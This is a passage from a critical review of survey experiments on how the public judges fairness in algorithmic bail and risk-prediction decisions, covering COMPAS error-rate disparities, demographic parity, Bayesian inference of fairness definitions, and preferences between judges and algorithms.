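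The written explanations offer little insight into participants' choices. In 34% of them, participants said only that the chosen property was fairer or less biased, and another 26% were too vague to interpret.

People can care about accuracy even if few of them support making it equal across groups. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions in four settings. In the prison-sentencing scenario, 80% of those who had to choose between correct results and avoiding favouritism towards one group put correct results first, and 45% of the same respondents accepted strong favouritism in return. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues asked about overall accuracy, while Harrison and colleagues asked whether accuracy should be equal across groups.

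The appeal of equal accuracy may also depend on what people know about the groups. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about a system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. Participants first read how accurate a model was when trained on each race separately. When these figures were equal or absent, they favoured a final system with equal accuracy. When the figures differed, say 95% and 85%, they tended to rate a system that kept the difference as fairer. The finding may not carry over to bail, because the scenario was medical and the participants came largely from university mailing lists and data-science groups. But Harrison and colleagues gave no reason for the gaps in their charts, so their participants had to supply one.

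Harrison and colleagues suggest that the preference for equal false positives may partly explain the anger over COMPAS, which they describe as having equal accuracy but unequal false positive rates. The link is loose because equal accuracy is different from both calibration and predictive parity, the properties in the impossibility results. The preference for equal false positives over equal bail rates is also less settled than it appears in the table, because Srivastava and colleagues had found the most support for demographic parity a year earlier.

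By late 2026 nobody appears to have repeated the experiment or reanalysed its data. Later papers sometimes describe the result too broadly. For example, *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as a preference for bail algorithms with equal false positive rates. Six of the twelve conditions offered a model with equal false positive rates, but participants significantly preferred that model in only three of those six.

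In the other nine conditions, participants were split, with at least 24.4% favouring each model and at least 8.9% saying they would "definitely" choose it. A city that adopted either model would have disappointed a sizeable minority, which is one reason Harrison and colleagues doubt that a survey could settle the choice.

### Using race to make another property equal

In three of the six pairings, one model used race as an input and was equal across groups in accuracy, false positives or bail rates, while the other left race out and was unequal in that same property. Participants showed no significant preference in any of these pairings, whichever group had the worse figures.

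Some participants objected on principle to a model using race. One called race "irrelevant to the decision being made" and accepted unequal accuracy to leave it out. Another chose the model that used race, which had equal false positive rates, but explained the choice by saying it was "much more accurate overall", which the charts did not show.

Most participants who liked the model without race seem to have assumed that race had no influence on its predictions. Harrison and colleagues had deliberately not mentioned proxies, which are other inputs that correlate with race. When a model left race out but still had a disparity, only 6.2% of the written answers treated the disparity as a sign that race or another sensitive variable had influenced the model anyway. One of these participants looked at the unequal bail rates and wrote that race "clearly" was a factor. Real tools contain many proxies,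 so participants who supported leaving race out may have wanted something that leaving it out does not achieve.

### Whether it mattered which group lost out

Participants seemed to judge the same disparity more harshly when it hurt Black defendants. One model had equal bail rates but unequal false positive rates. When Black defendants had the higher false positive rate, 68.9% of participants called the model mostly or completely biased, compared with 39.5% when white defendants did. Another model left race out and had unequal bail rates. When white defendants got bail less often, 80.6% thought the model was mostly or completely fair, compared with 51.2% when Black defendants got bail less often.

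Neither difference was statistically significant in Harrison and colleagues' analysis. Taken alone, a gap as large as either one would occur by chance less than 1% of the time on a simple comparison of two percentages. But these are two of the largest gaps among many comparisons, and with enough comparisons, some large gaps will appear by chance. A study with a few hundred people in each version could settle whether the differences are real.

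Only ten of the 502 participants cited which group the model disadvantaged as a reason for their choice. One of them, who was white, chose the model that was more accurate for white defendants. Another noticed that a model was harder on white people, but thought this might be "a wash" because the bail system as a whole is harder on Black people.

The sample was too small to show whether Black and white participants reacted differently. It was 76% white and 10% Black, with about four Black participants in each condition. A statistical model of all the ratings showed no clear link to participants' own race, but it did not test whether such a link depended on which group was worse off.

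A later bail experiment by Lima and colleagues, with 595 people in the United States, was large enough to compare white and non-white participants. Some participants read about an algorithm that was more likely to recommend release for members of historically marginalised groups than for other defendants with similar charges and records. Others read about one that favoured historically privileged groups, one that treated everyone alike, or one whose treatment of different groups was not described. On average, participants rated the two kinds of favouritism about equally badly. But non-white participants found the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups fairer than white participants did, and they trusted and supported it more.

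That algorithm openly favoured one group, which is different from a gap between two bars on a chart, and the vignette didn't name the groups. Still, an average over a mostly white sample can hide this kind of disagreement. The percentages from the 2020 experiment mainly describe what white participants thought.

### How a model can be unbiased and still unfair

Participants were more willing to call a model unbiased than fair. Across the twelve conditions, their ratings leaned significantly towards unbiased for 16 of the 24 models and leaned towards biased for one. Their ratings leaned towards unfair for six models and towards fair for one, the model that did not use race and gave bail to Black defendants more often.

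One participant said a model with equal false positive rates was not biased, because it mistakenly denied bail to Black and white defendants equally often, but was only somewhat fair, because 35% "still seems like a high error rate". On this view, bias depends on the difference between the groups, while fairness also depends on how many people are mistakenly denied bail. The participant described the figure as 35% of white and Black people, without limiting it to those who would have appeared in court, and so may have thought the model made more mistakes than it did.

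None of the criteria in the impossibility results captures this complaint. Error-rate balance can hold whether the false positive rate is 35% in both groups or 5% in both, but a defendant has good reason to care about the difference.

Harrison and colleagues found that 39% of participants rated at least one model as unbiased but not fair. The view may have been less common than that, because they counted "somewhat biased" as unbiased and "somewhat fair" as unfair. The 39% therefore includes people who answered "somewhat" to both questions, who may only have meant that the model was moderately biased and moderately fair. Some participants did rate a model as both "not at all biased" and "not at all fair", so the scale alone does not explain the distinction.

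Participants most often called a model unbiased but unfair when it had equal bail rates and a higher false positive rate for white defendants (42% of ratings). High but equal false positive rates cannot explain this, because the rates differed. Perhaps some participants didn't regard a disparity against white defendants as bias but still disliked the errors. Participants almost never called a model biased but fair.

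### Preferring a judge to either model

In eight of the twelve conditions, participants significantly preferred a human judge to either model, with 58.3% to 80.5% saying they would probably or definitely choose the judge. In the other four, they had no significant preference. The 80.5% came from the condition that paired false positives with accuracy and in which white defendants had the worse figures, even though most participants there had just chosen the model with equal false positives.

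A high fairness rating did not persuade most participants to choose a model either. One condition included the model that 80.6% rated mostly or completely fair, yet only 44.4% of participants there preferred a model to a judge, the highest share in any condition. About half of the participants who thought neither of their two models was biased still preferred the judge.

More than three-quarters of those who explained a preference for the judge said judges can look at each case individually. Others mentioned accountability or moral reasoning. In the two conditions where models did best, 47% of model supporters said people are fallible or models are more objective. Both sides appealed to impartiality. One participant trusted a judge to "take race out of the equation", while a model supporter wrote that human beings are "biased and easily manipulated".

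The comparison favoured the judge, because participants saw charts of the models' mistakes but no figures for the judge's. They could imagine a careful judge who made few errors and treated everyone alike. Their answers show that they were reluctant to hand bail decisions to models with these visible flaws, but they might have answered differently if a third chart had given a judge's false positive rates by race.

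Harrison and colleagues also offered no option in which a judge uses a model's prediction, which is how courts normally use risk scores. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested such arrangements for predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Participants rated the procedure fairest when an official made the decision and used the machine's prediction as extra information, and least fair when it was fully automated. They rated an official working alone about as fair as one who mostly followed the machine.

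Their experiment did not cover bail, and the bail studies they review had mixed results. In one, a representative sample of Americans liked the use of a computer algorithm less than other expert procedures. In another, 600 participants thought bail decisions were equally fair whether or not a computer program helped the judge.

More recent evidence also suggests a modest preference for people over machines in criminal justice. In Bosri and colleagues' sentencing scenario, 45.7% of participants found human decisions acceptable, compared with 32.9% for automated ones. The gap was much wider for hiring, where the figures were 75.8% and 44.3%. Neither way of deciding a prison sentence was acceptable to most participants, which a forced choice between a judge and a model would not have shown.

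Surveys outside Mechanical Turk have also found doubts about algorithms in bail decisions. Palo Alto University's *Bail reform* summarises a survey by Nicholas Scurich and Daniel Krauss of a representative sample of 420 Californians. At the time, the state was planning to replace money bail with a system in which judges would use risk scores. Only 16% of respondents expected the algorithm to reduce racial and economic disparities. The rest were split almost evenly between those who expected no difference and those who expected the disparities to get worse.

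## Inferring a person's definition of fairness from repeated choices

A person can have a consistent sense of what is discriminatory without being able to state it as a rule. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tried to infer the rule from people's choices. They showed participants a series of small cases, asked which of two algorithms was more discriminatory in each, and calculated which definition of fairness best predicted the answers.

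Because of the media coverage of COMPAS, the researchers preregistered a prediction that most answers about recidivism would fit equal false negative or false positive rates. Instead, the answers of 80 of the 100 participants matched demographic parity. Whether this shows that those 80 people believe in demographic parity depends on how the method infers definitions from answers.

### What participants saw

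Srivastava and colleagues asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers about predicting crime and 100 about predicting skin cancer. They paid each worker $5 and required an approval rating of 99%. The introduction to the crime scenario told workers that judges use predictions in sentencing, and that a mistake could mean an unjustly long sentence or a crime that a court could have prevented.

Participants answered up to 20 questions. Each question showed ten defendants, with colours marking their race and sex, along with whether each defendant reoffended and what two algorithms had predicted. The two algorithms were always equally accurate overall. For each question, participants picked the algorithm they thought was more discriminatory and wrote their reason.

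The method compared participants' answers with four candidate definitions of fairness, each of which requires a different rate to be the same in every group.

| Candidate | Rate that should be equal |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of everyone predicted to reoffend |
| Equal accuracy | Share of everyone with a wrong prediction |
| Predictive parity | Share of those predicted to reoffend who did not |
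| False negative parity | Share of reoffenders predicted not to reoffend |

Equal false positive rates were missing from the list, although they were ProPublica's main concern and half of what Srivastava and colleagues had predicted.

### From a definition to a probability

Usually both algorithms violate a definition to some extent, so the method needs a measure of how badly. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, had proposed borrowing the indices that economists use for unequal incomes. Srivastava and colleagues used one of these, the generalized entropy index. For N groups with rates b₁ to b_N and an average rate of μ, it is

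E = (1/2N) × Σ [(b_G/μ)² − 1]

With two groups, this simplifies to

E = ½ × [(b₁ − b₂)/(b₁ + b₂)]²

The index is 0 when the rates are equal and 0.5 when one of them is zero. It measures the gap relative to the average, so rates of 10% and 20% are as unequal as rates of 40% and 80%.

The method assumes that people tend to pick the algorithm that is more unequal by their own definition, but not always. It uses a softmax function, which turns the two index values into a probability:

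P(participant picks algorithm 1) = 1/(1 + e^(E₂ − E₁))

In this invented question, four of five men and two of five women reoffended. Algorithm 1 predicts that three men and one woman will reoffend, and is right about two of the men and the woman. Algorithm 2 predicts that three men and three women will reoffend, and is right about all three men and one of the women. Each algorithm makes four mistakes.

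| Candidate | Algorithm 1: men, women | E₁ | Algorithm 2: men, women | E₂ | Chance of picking algorithm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 60%, 20% | 0.125 | 60%, 60% | 0 | 53.1% |
| Equal accuracy | 60%, 20% | 0.125 | 20%, 60% | 0.125 | 50% |
| Predictive parity | 33%, 0% | 0.5 | 0%, 67% | 0.5 | 50% |
| False negative parity | 50%, 50% | 0 | 25%, 50% | 0.056 | 48.6% |

Suppose the participant picks algorithm 1. Each of the four candidate definitions started with a probability of 25%. Bayes' rule multiplies that by the chance of picking algorithm 1 under that definition, then divides by the average of the four chances, which is 50.4%. The probability of demographic parity rises to 0.25 × 0.531/0.504, or 26.3%. The probability of false negative parity falls to 24.1%, and the other two fall to 24.8% each. These become the starting probabilities for the next question.

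The inference depends partly on choices that Srivastava and colleagues could have made differently. They call their softmax one reasonable choice among many. They also measured the inequality of wrong predictions, whereas Speicher and colleagues had measured the inequality of correct ones. In the example, the two algorithms are equally bad on predictive parity when wrong predictions are counted. When correct predictions are counted, the rates are 67% and 100% for algorithm 1 and 100% and 33% for algorithm 2. The index is then 0.02 for algorithm 1 and 0.125 for algorithm 2, so someone who cares about predictive parity should pick algorithm 2.

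### Choosing the next question

One answer changed the probability of demographic parity by little more than a percentage point. If every question were this weak, a participant who held demographic parity would typically have to answer about a thousand of them before the method gave that definition a probability of 80%. Random questions are often weak because several definitions may favor the same algorithm, or the two algorithms may be almost equally fair under those definitions. When Srivastava and colleagues simulated participants who answered random questions, the method needed at least 600 answers to identify the right definition with high probability.

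They therefore chose the questions with a method from *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010). Golovin and colleagues had used it to find which economic theory best described how each of 11 people chose between lotteries, asking each person 30 questions.

The bank held 9,262 questions, and the program picked the first one at random. After each answer, it considered the remaining questions one by one. For each, it calculated how likely either answer was and what the probabilities of the four definitions would be afterwards. It then asked the question with the highest value of

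Δ = Σ_o P(o) × Σ_i P(h_i | o)² − Σ_i P(h_i)²

where o is one of the two possible answers, h_i is one of the four definitions, and all the probabilities take earlier answers into account. The sum of the squared probabilities is 0.25 when all four definitions are equally likely and 1 when one is certain, so Δ is the expected gain in certainty.

The example question would raise the sum only from 0.25 to about 0.2503. The gain would be about forty times larger if demographic parity favored one algorithm as strongly as possible and the other three definitions favored the other as strongly as possible. In the simulations, about 20 questions chosen this way were enough.

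### Which definitions the answers matched

Srivastava and colleagues counted a participant as matched if one definition ended with a probability above 80%.

| Matched definition | Crime scenario | Cancer scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 80% | 73% |
| Equal accuracy | 0% | 3% |
| Predictive parity | 2% | 0% |
| False negative parity | 4% | 0% |
| None | 14% | 24% |

Both of their predictions about the definitions failed. They had expected equal accuracy for cancer, but it matched only three people. In the crime scenario, predictive parity, the property Northpointe had defended, matched two people.

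Careless clicking is unlikely to explain why participants' choices often matched demographic parity. When Srivastava and colleagues simulated people who answered at random, the simulated answers did not often match it.

The result was also similar across racial and political groups. In the crime scenario, demographic parity matched the choices of 82% of white and 72% of non-white participants, and of 80% of liberals and 74% of conservatives. But about three-quarters of the participants were liberal and about two-thirds were white, so the differences between groups could be larger than these figures suggest.

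### Whether these participants held demographic parity

Demographic parity is the only one of the four candidate definitions that doesn't use the true outcomes. Someone who finds the outcomes hard to read might just count how many men and women each algorithm predicts will reoffend. In the example, that person would count three men and one woman for algorithm 1 and three of each for algorithm 2, and so pick algorithm 1. Someone who believes in demographic parity on principle would make the same choice. The method uses only people's choices, so it would score both as holding demographic parity.

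Comparing only the predictions is easier than checking false negative parity, which requires a participant to find the reoffenders in each group, count how many the algorithm missed, turn the counts into rates, and repeat this for the other algorithm. Participants' written reasons suggest that at least some of them looked only at the predictions. A typical reason from the demographic parity group was that the algorithm "expected only black females" to reoffend. These participants may have thought the outcomes irrelevant, or they may just not have worked through them. One participant did see the problem with ignoring outcomes and asked afterwards, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

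Independent evidence suggests that rules involving true outcomes are harder to follow. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) gave each of 349 people one of four fairness rules for hiring and tested whether they understood it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overall average score was 0.53, and scores for the false negative rule were 0.11 lower than those for demographic parity. The false negative rule concerned qualified applicants who got no offer. Several participants found that situation puzzling, so the gap may be smaller in criminal risk prediction, where the rule concerns reoffenders whom a tool misses.

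Saha and colleagues had earlier surveyed 147 people about demographic parity alone. Those who disagreed with the rule answered an average of 7.0 of 9 comprehension questions correctly, compared with 5.5 for those who agreed. Some support for demographic parity may therefore come from people who don't understand what it requires.

Srivastava and colleagues ran a small test in which participants didn't have to do the arithmetic themselves. A menu showed the disparities under all four definitions, and participants chose their reason from it. In the crime scenario, 17 of 20 people still matched demographic parity. This is the best evidence that the main result wasn't just due to trouble with arithmetic, although participants may not have understood what each rate meant. With only 20 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

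In the cancer scenario, only 9 of 20 participants (45%) matched demographic parity, down from 73% in the main experiment. Srivastava and colleagues say the majority favoured demographic parity even with the menu, but 9 of 20 is not a majority, and a drop this large would seldom happen by chance. Demographic parity is also a strange goal for a cancer test. If more men than women have the disease, the test can meet that goal only by missing some men who have it or wrongly flagging some healthy women. Perhaps many people in the main cancer experiment were just comparing the number of positive predictions, and stopped doing so when they saw the other disparities.

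### A definition missing from the list

A match means only that one candidate definition predicted a participant's answers much better than the other three. Srivastava and colleagues assumed that at least one of the four represented people's judgements well. A participant who cared about equal false positive rates had no correct category. An algorithm that predicts that more people in one group will reoffend will often also have a higher false positive rate for that group, so such a participant could easily have been matched to demographic parity.

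Srivastava and colleagues did a further run using the menu, with 50 people per scenario, and replaced demographic parity with equal false positive rates and equal false omission rates. The false omission rate is the share of people predicted not to reoffend who do. In the crime scenario, 32% of participants made choices that matched equal false positive rates, 18% matched equal false negative rates and 50% matched none of the definitions. In the cancer scenario, 28% matched equal accuracy, 18% matched equal false positive rates, 2% matched predictive parity and 52% matched none.

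Many participants could not be matched to a definition once demographic parity was removed as an option, and Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for demographic parity. That is reasonable, but half the participants in the crime scenario of the same run gave answers that fitted one of the two error rates. Some of them may have been counting positive predictions, and fitted an error rate only because false positives tend to rise with positive predictions. Others may have cared about the error rate itself. No run included both demographic parity and equal false positive rates, so the experiment does not show which would fit more participants, though Harrison and colleagues later compared the two directly.

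Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, showed that choosing questions adaptively can itself bias the result when the truth is not among the candidates. The bias was worse when the candidates were further from the truth and milder when the model assumed noisier answers. The softmax assumes very noisy answers, which should limit the bias. Under this assumption, with two groups, even someone firmly committed to a definition picks the more unequal algorithm at most 62% of the time.

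Asking people directly has given different results. Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024), in *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders*, explained four definitions to 1,000 people in each of four countries and asked which suited hiring and awards. Americans most often chose the rule that qualified people in every group should have the same chance of selection, which does depend on true outcomes. But they counted only respondents who answered at least half of the comprehension questions correctly, which left 284 of the 1,000 Americans. In *I think this is fair* (2025), participants seemed to decide whether they cared about individuals or groups before choosing a metric. All four definitions that Srivastava and colleagues tested compare groups, so their study could not detect someone who mainly wanted similar individuals to get similar treatment.

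How models are presented also affects people's choices. *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023) found that participants chose the fairer of two models 49.8% of the time when they read about the models in text, but only 34.8% when they saw bar charts.

Srivastava and colleagues' experiment shows that most participants, when they had to spot discrimination quickly, looked at which groups got the bad predictions, but it is much weaker evidence that they would want a court to equalise those predictions after thinking about who went on to reoffend. Researchers could test whether participants considered the true outcomes by hiding them from half the participants. If both halves gave the same answers, people were probably ignoring the outcomes. Srivastava and colleagues also published the raw answers and explanations, so anyone could count how many explanations mention outcomes.

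Other researchers have already built on the idea that demographic parity matches public opinion. For example, *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) measures the fairness of decisions by demographic parity, partly because earlier studies had found it closer to lay perceptions of fairness than competing metrics were.

### Accuracy against equality

Srivastava and colleagues had also predicted that people would care more about accuracy and less about equality when the stakes were high. They tested this in a separate survey that asked people to choose among three algorithms.

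| Algorithm | Overall accuracy | Accuracy for women | Accuracy for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| 2 | 91% | 90% | 92% |
| 3 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The high-stakes scenarios concerned prison terms of at least a year in court and skin cancer in medicine, and the low-stakes scenarios concerned bail and flu symptoms. As predicted, participants gave more weight to accuracy when the stakes were high.

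The survey is a poor test of how much people would give up for equality. Algorithm 3 is equal but less accurate than algorithm 1 for both women and men, so even someone who cared only about how women fared would prefer algorithm 1. The real trade-off is between algorithms 1 and 2, since choosing algorithm 2 raises accuracy for women by one percentage point and lowers it for men by seven. The bail version also described the harm of a wrong prediction as a needless payment of $2,000, without mentioning that a defendant who couldn't pay might go to jail. The groups were women and men, so the answers may not apply to race.

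### Building a definition from people's judgements

Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, did without a list of candidates. They started from equality of opportunity, an idea from economics and philosophy. It holds that people who are equally deserving should have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances:

F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d)

Here d is what a person deserves, c and c′ are any two sets of circumstances that should not matter, u is how much the person benefits from the decision, and F is the distribution of that benefit.

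Many existing definitions of fairness are special cases of this formula. If "circumstances" means race, "desert" means whether the person will reoffend, and "benefit" means the prediction, the formula becomes error-rate balance. Error-rate balance therefore assumes that only future reoffending affects what a defendant deserves. Yaghini and colleagues asked people to define the three parts themselves.

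The 90 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, answered 55 questions each. Five asked whether it was acceptable for race, gender, age, the seriousness of the charge or prior convictions to affect a decision. Another 25 each showed two defendants based on COMPAS records, along with whether each would reoffend, and asked who deserved more leniency. The defendants differed in no more than two respects, to keep the comparisons manageable. The last 25 added COMPAS's prediction and asked which defendant would benefit more from the decision.

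Yaghini and colleagues then estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature. They assumed that the chance of picking the first defendant was Φ(δ · difference in features), where δ is the list of weights and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. In the average weights below, a positive number means the feature made a defendant seem more deserving of leniency, or more likely to benefit.

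| Feature | Weight for desert | Weight for benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Male | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Under 25 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Felony charge | −0.46 | −0.09 |
| Prior convictions | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Will reoffend | −0.41 | −0.18 |
| Predicted to reoffend | not shown | −0.43 |

On these weights, a felony charge counts slightly more against a defendant than future reoffending does, whereas error-rate balance doesn't take the charge into account. If two defendants were otherwise identical, but one had a felony charge and wouldn't reoffend while the other had a lesser charge and would, a participant with average weights would favour the second about 52% of the time.

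The large weight on reoffending is also hard to reconcile with widespread support for demographic parity, which ignores outcomes. People used the outcomes when only two defendants were on the screen, which fits the suspicion that many participants in the 2019 experiment ignored them because there were too many to follow. However, a question about what two people deserve differs from one about discrimination between groups. Some of Yaghini and colleagues' participants objected to using the outcomes at all, because a judge would not know them at the time of the decision. Someone with that view could have ignored them on purpose in the 2019 experiment.

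Yaghini and colleagues also trained a model on COMPAS data to satisfy the new definition, and found that it spread benefits more equally than models built on existing definitions. But they measured benefit with their own participants' weights, which favored the new definition.

Most participants said that neither race nor gender should affect a decision, yet on average they thought non-white and female defendants deserved more leniency than otherwise identical white and male ones. The effect of race was small. Between two defendants who differed only in race, a participant with average weights would favour the non-white one 54% of the time. Some participants had pointed out that a biased system gives certain races more prior convictions, so they may have been correcting for that. The weight on being non-white also differed by politics. It was 0.16 among liberals, who made up 65% of the participants,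 and 0.01 among conservatives.

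## Weighing racial equality of errors against crime and wrongful detention

Harrison and colleagues' bail experiment showed which of two models people preferred, but not how much crime or wrongful detention they would accept in exchange for equal error rates. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, tried to measure this with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between profiles whose features vary randomly and separately, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature affects the choice. Respondents gave the most weight to crime, less to wrongful detention, and the least to the racial gap in wrongful detention.

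### What respondents chose between

The survey ran in mid-2022, and 9,030 US adults completed it. They came from an online panel of volunteers, with quotas to match the population on gender, age, region, race, income and education. Of these, 4,784 judged pretrial release and the rest judged bank loans.

Respondents in the pretrial half first read why a court might jail defendants before trial and why it might release them. They also read that mistakes can lead to crime, to the jailing of people who pose little risk, and to false positive rates that differ by race. According to the text, this racial difference raises "concerns about fairness and race-based discrimination." To continue, respondents had to correctly answer two questions about the reading, one of them on false positives.

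Each respondent then compared ten pairs of decision-makers. Depending on the condition, a pair was two judges, two algorithms or one of each. Here is an invented pair:

| | Decision-maker 1 | Decision-maker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant crime rate | 25% | 30% |
| White false positive rate | 20% | 30% |
| Minority false positive rate | 40% | 30% |

The survey defined the crime rate as the percentage of defendants who commit a crime after being mistakenly released. The false positive rates were the percentages of low-risk white and minority defendants whom the decision-maker mistakenly held in jail. For each profile, the survey software independently drew these three rates as whole numbers between 10 and 50. Respondents picked the decision-maker they preferred and rated each one's performance from 1 to 7.

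Bansak and Paulson measured unfairness as the absolute difference between the two groups' false positive rates, which is 20 points for decision-maker 1 and zero for decision-maker 2. The measure is the same whichever group has the higher rate. The table did not show the difference, so respondents had to work it out themselves.

### How much each point counted

A linear regression on all the pretrial choices estimates how much one extra percentage point changes the chance that a respondent would choose a profile.

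| Measure | Coefficient | Effect of a 20-point increase on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Crime rate | −0.011 | −22 points |
| Minority false positive rate | −0.008 | −16 points |
| White false positive rate | −0.006 | −12 points |
| Gap between the two rates | −0.002 | −4 points |

The order was the same for bank loans, where the loan default rate took the place of the crime rate.

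Based on the coefficients, removing a 20-point racial gap raises a profile's chance by 20 × 0.002, or 4 points. Lowering both false positive rates by three points raises it by 3 × (0.008 + 0.006), or 4.2 points. Respondents therefore valued removing the gap about as much as cutting wrongful detention by three points for everyone, or cutting the crime rate by less than four points.

This is the value of the gap alone, with everything else unchanged. In practice, a gap can close only if at least one of the false positive rates changes, and respondents cared about those rates too. In the invented pair, decision-maker 2 has a minority rate ten points lower, which adds 8 points, a white rate ten points higher, which subtracts 6, and no gap, which adds 4. The net gain of 6 points roughly offsets decision-maker 2's crime rate, which is five points higher, so respondents would split almost evenly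 between the two. The small coefficient on the gap therefore doesn't mean that people would reject every move towards equal error rates that makes other outcomes worse.

However, most people apparently didn't want equality if it meant jailing more white defendants by mistake and helped no minority defendants. Suppose a third decision-maker matches decision-maker 1 on crime but has false positive rates of 40% for both groups. Raising the white rate by 20 points lowers support for the third decision-maker by 12 points, and removing the gap raises it by only 4. On these coefficients, about 58% would choose decision-maker 1, despite its unequal rates.

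The −0.002 coefficient on racial disparity somewhat understates respondents' concern about race, because they also put a third more weight on wrongful detention of minority defendants than of white defendants. The same choices can be described by a rule that subtracts 0.007 for each point of wrongful detention in either group, plus 0.003 for each point by which the minority rate exceeds the white rate, or 0.001 for each point by which the white rate exceeds the minority rate. Under this rule, a 20-point gap that hurts minority defendants matters as much as a cut of about four points in both false positive rates, rather than three. That is still little weight for a gap about the size of the one ProPublica reported.

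### What people said they wanted

After the ten comparisons, respondents ranked three goals for pretrial decisions: 54% put a low crime rate first, 26% put equal false positive rates for white and minority defendants first, and 20% put a low false positive rate first. More respondents therefore prioritized equality than avoiding wrongful detention, although their choices in the comparisons had given wrongful detention far more weight than equality. The answers about loans followed the same pattern.

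The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a ranking doesn't show how much of one goal a person would give up for another. But Bansak and Paulson also analysed the choices separately according to which goal people ranked first, and the weights hardly differed. The crime rate had a strong effect in every group, though its size varied, and the order of the other three measures stayed broadly the same. Even people who had just ranked equality first did not, on the whole, choose as though the gap mattered more than the rates themselves.

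Bansak and Paulson suggest that people may support equality in principle but less so when it requires a trade-off, or that they may have said what they thought was socially acceptable. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, though a conjoint experiment should reduce the second problem because people choosing between whole profiles don't have to reveal which attribute decided their choice. Some people may also have sincerely put equality first but not calculated the difference between the two rates each of the ten times.

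The difference matters for politics because public debate often raises the racial gap by itself. In 2020, Californians voted down their state's plan to replace money bail after an opposition campaign that cost about $10 million and portrayed risk assessments as discriminatory. The lead argument against the plan in the official voter guide was also about bias against minorities and the poor. A voter could find that argument persuasive and still, when choosing from a table, prefer a decision-maker with less crime and a wider racial gap.

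### Differences by race and party

Most of the groups that Bansak and Paulson compared gave the most weight to crime and the least to the racial gap in errors. The groups differed most clearly in whose wrongful detention they weighted more. Non-white respondents and Democrats put much more weight on the false positive rate for minority defendants than on the rate for white defendants. White respondents showed a smaller difference, and Republicans showed none. In terms of the alternative rule above, Republicans objected about equally to a gap in either direction, while Democrats objected more when minority defendants had the higher rate.

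Both parties wanted fewer errors of every kind, but they disagreed about how heavily to count errors against minority defendants.

### Judges against algorithms

For about a third of the pretrial respondents, 1,567 people, every choice was between a judge and an algorithm. The performance numbers for both came from the same ranges, so neither performed better on average. These respondents chose the judge about 54% of the time, 7.6 percentage points more often than the algorithm. They also rated the judges' performance higher. The preference for judges was 4.5 points among Democrats and 12.7 points among Republicans.

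Whether people chose the algorithm or the judge depended heavily on what they believed about real courts. About a third thought that algorithms were both fairer than judges and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. About 40% thought the same of judges and chose the judge 63% of the time. Respondents may have doubted the numbers in the table, or relied on their general impression of judges and algorithms when the numbers were close.

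Bansak and Paulson estimate that most people would choose an algorithm over an otherwise identical judge if the algorithm's crime rate were eight points lower. Their respondents' preference for a judge was much weaker than in Harrison and colleagues' survey, where respondents saw error rates for the models but none for the judge. The two surveys differed in other ways too, but a judge seems to lose much of the advantage when respondents can see the judge's error rates.

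The racial gap in errors affected people's choices about as much when the decision-maker was a judge as when it was an algorithm, so people did not hold algorithms to a stricter standard of equality. This is surprising given how much of the public argument has been about algorithmic bias.

The decision-makers described so far were either entirely human or entirely automated. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) added the arrangement that courts use, in which a human sees an algorithm's recommendation and has the final say. In two experiments, 7,651 people evaluated bail, sentencing and arbitration decisions made this way, by a human alone, or by an algorithm alone. They thought decisions by an algorithm alone were less fair than human ones, but adding a human with the final say removed the difference, even if that person barely examined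 the recommendation. The difference disappeared completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among some others. This may be bad for defendants, since a judge who approves every score without much thought could make the process look fairer without correcting any errors.

### Whether people overlooked the gap

The main result is most open to doubt because the tables showed respondents the crime rate and both false positive rates, but not the gap between the false positive rates. Finding the gap took only a simple subtraction, but someone working through ten tables might skip it. The small coefficient on the gap could therefore reflect inattention more than indifference.

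Bansak and Paulson ran two unplanned checks on whether the effort of subtracting had reduced the weight people gave the gap. They compared people who took more than the median time on the survey with people who took less, and people with a college degree with people without one. If the effort had mattered, slower or more educated people should have given the gap more weight. The estimates were almost identical, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

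This is somewhat reassuring, but time and education only roughly indicate whether a person subtracted one rate from the other. Someone may take a long time on a survey because they were interrupted. And if hardly anyone in either group compared the rates, the coefficients would also be equal and small. Bansak and Paulson acknowledge that they don't know how people would behave if the table displayed the gap. A version of the survey with the gap in a fourth row would be easy to run and would answer the question directly.

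### What a point of crime means

The first row's label, "defendant crime rate", may also have affected the result. It is vivid, while "false positive rate" is a technical term for how often harmless people are jailed. Bansak and Paulson acknowledge that the label could have made crime seem more important. It would have been fairer to pair "defendant crime rate" with "wrongful jailing rate", or "false negative rate" with "false positive rate".

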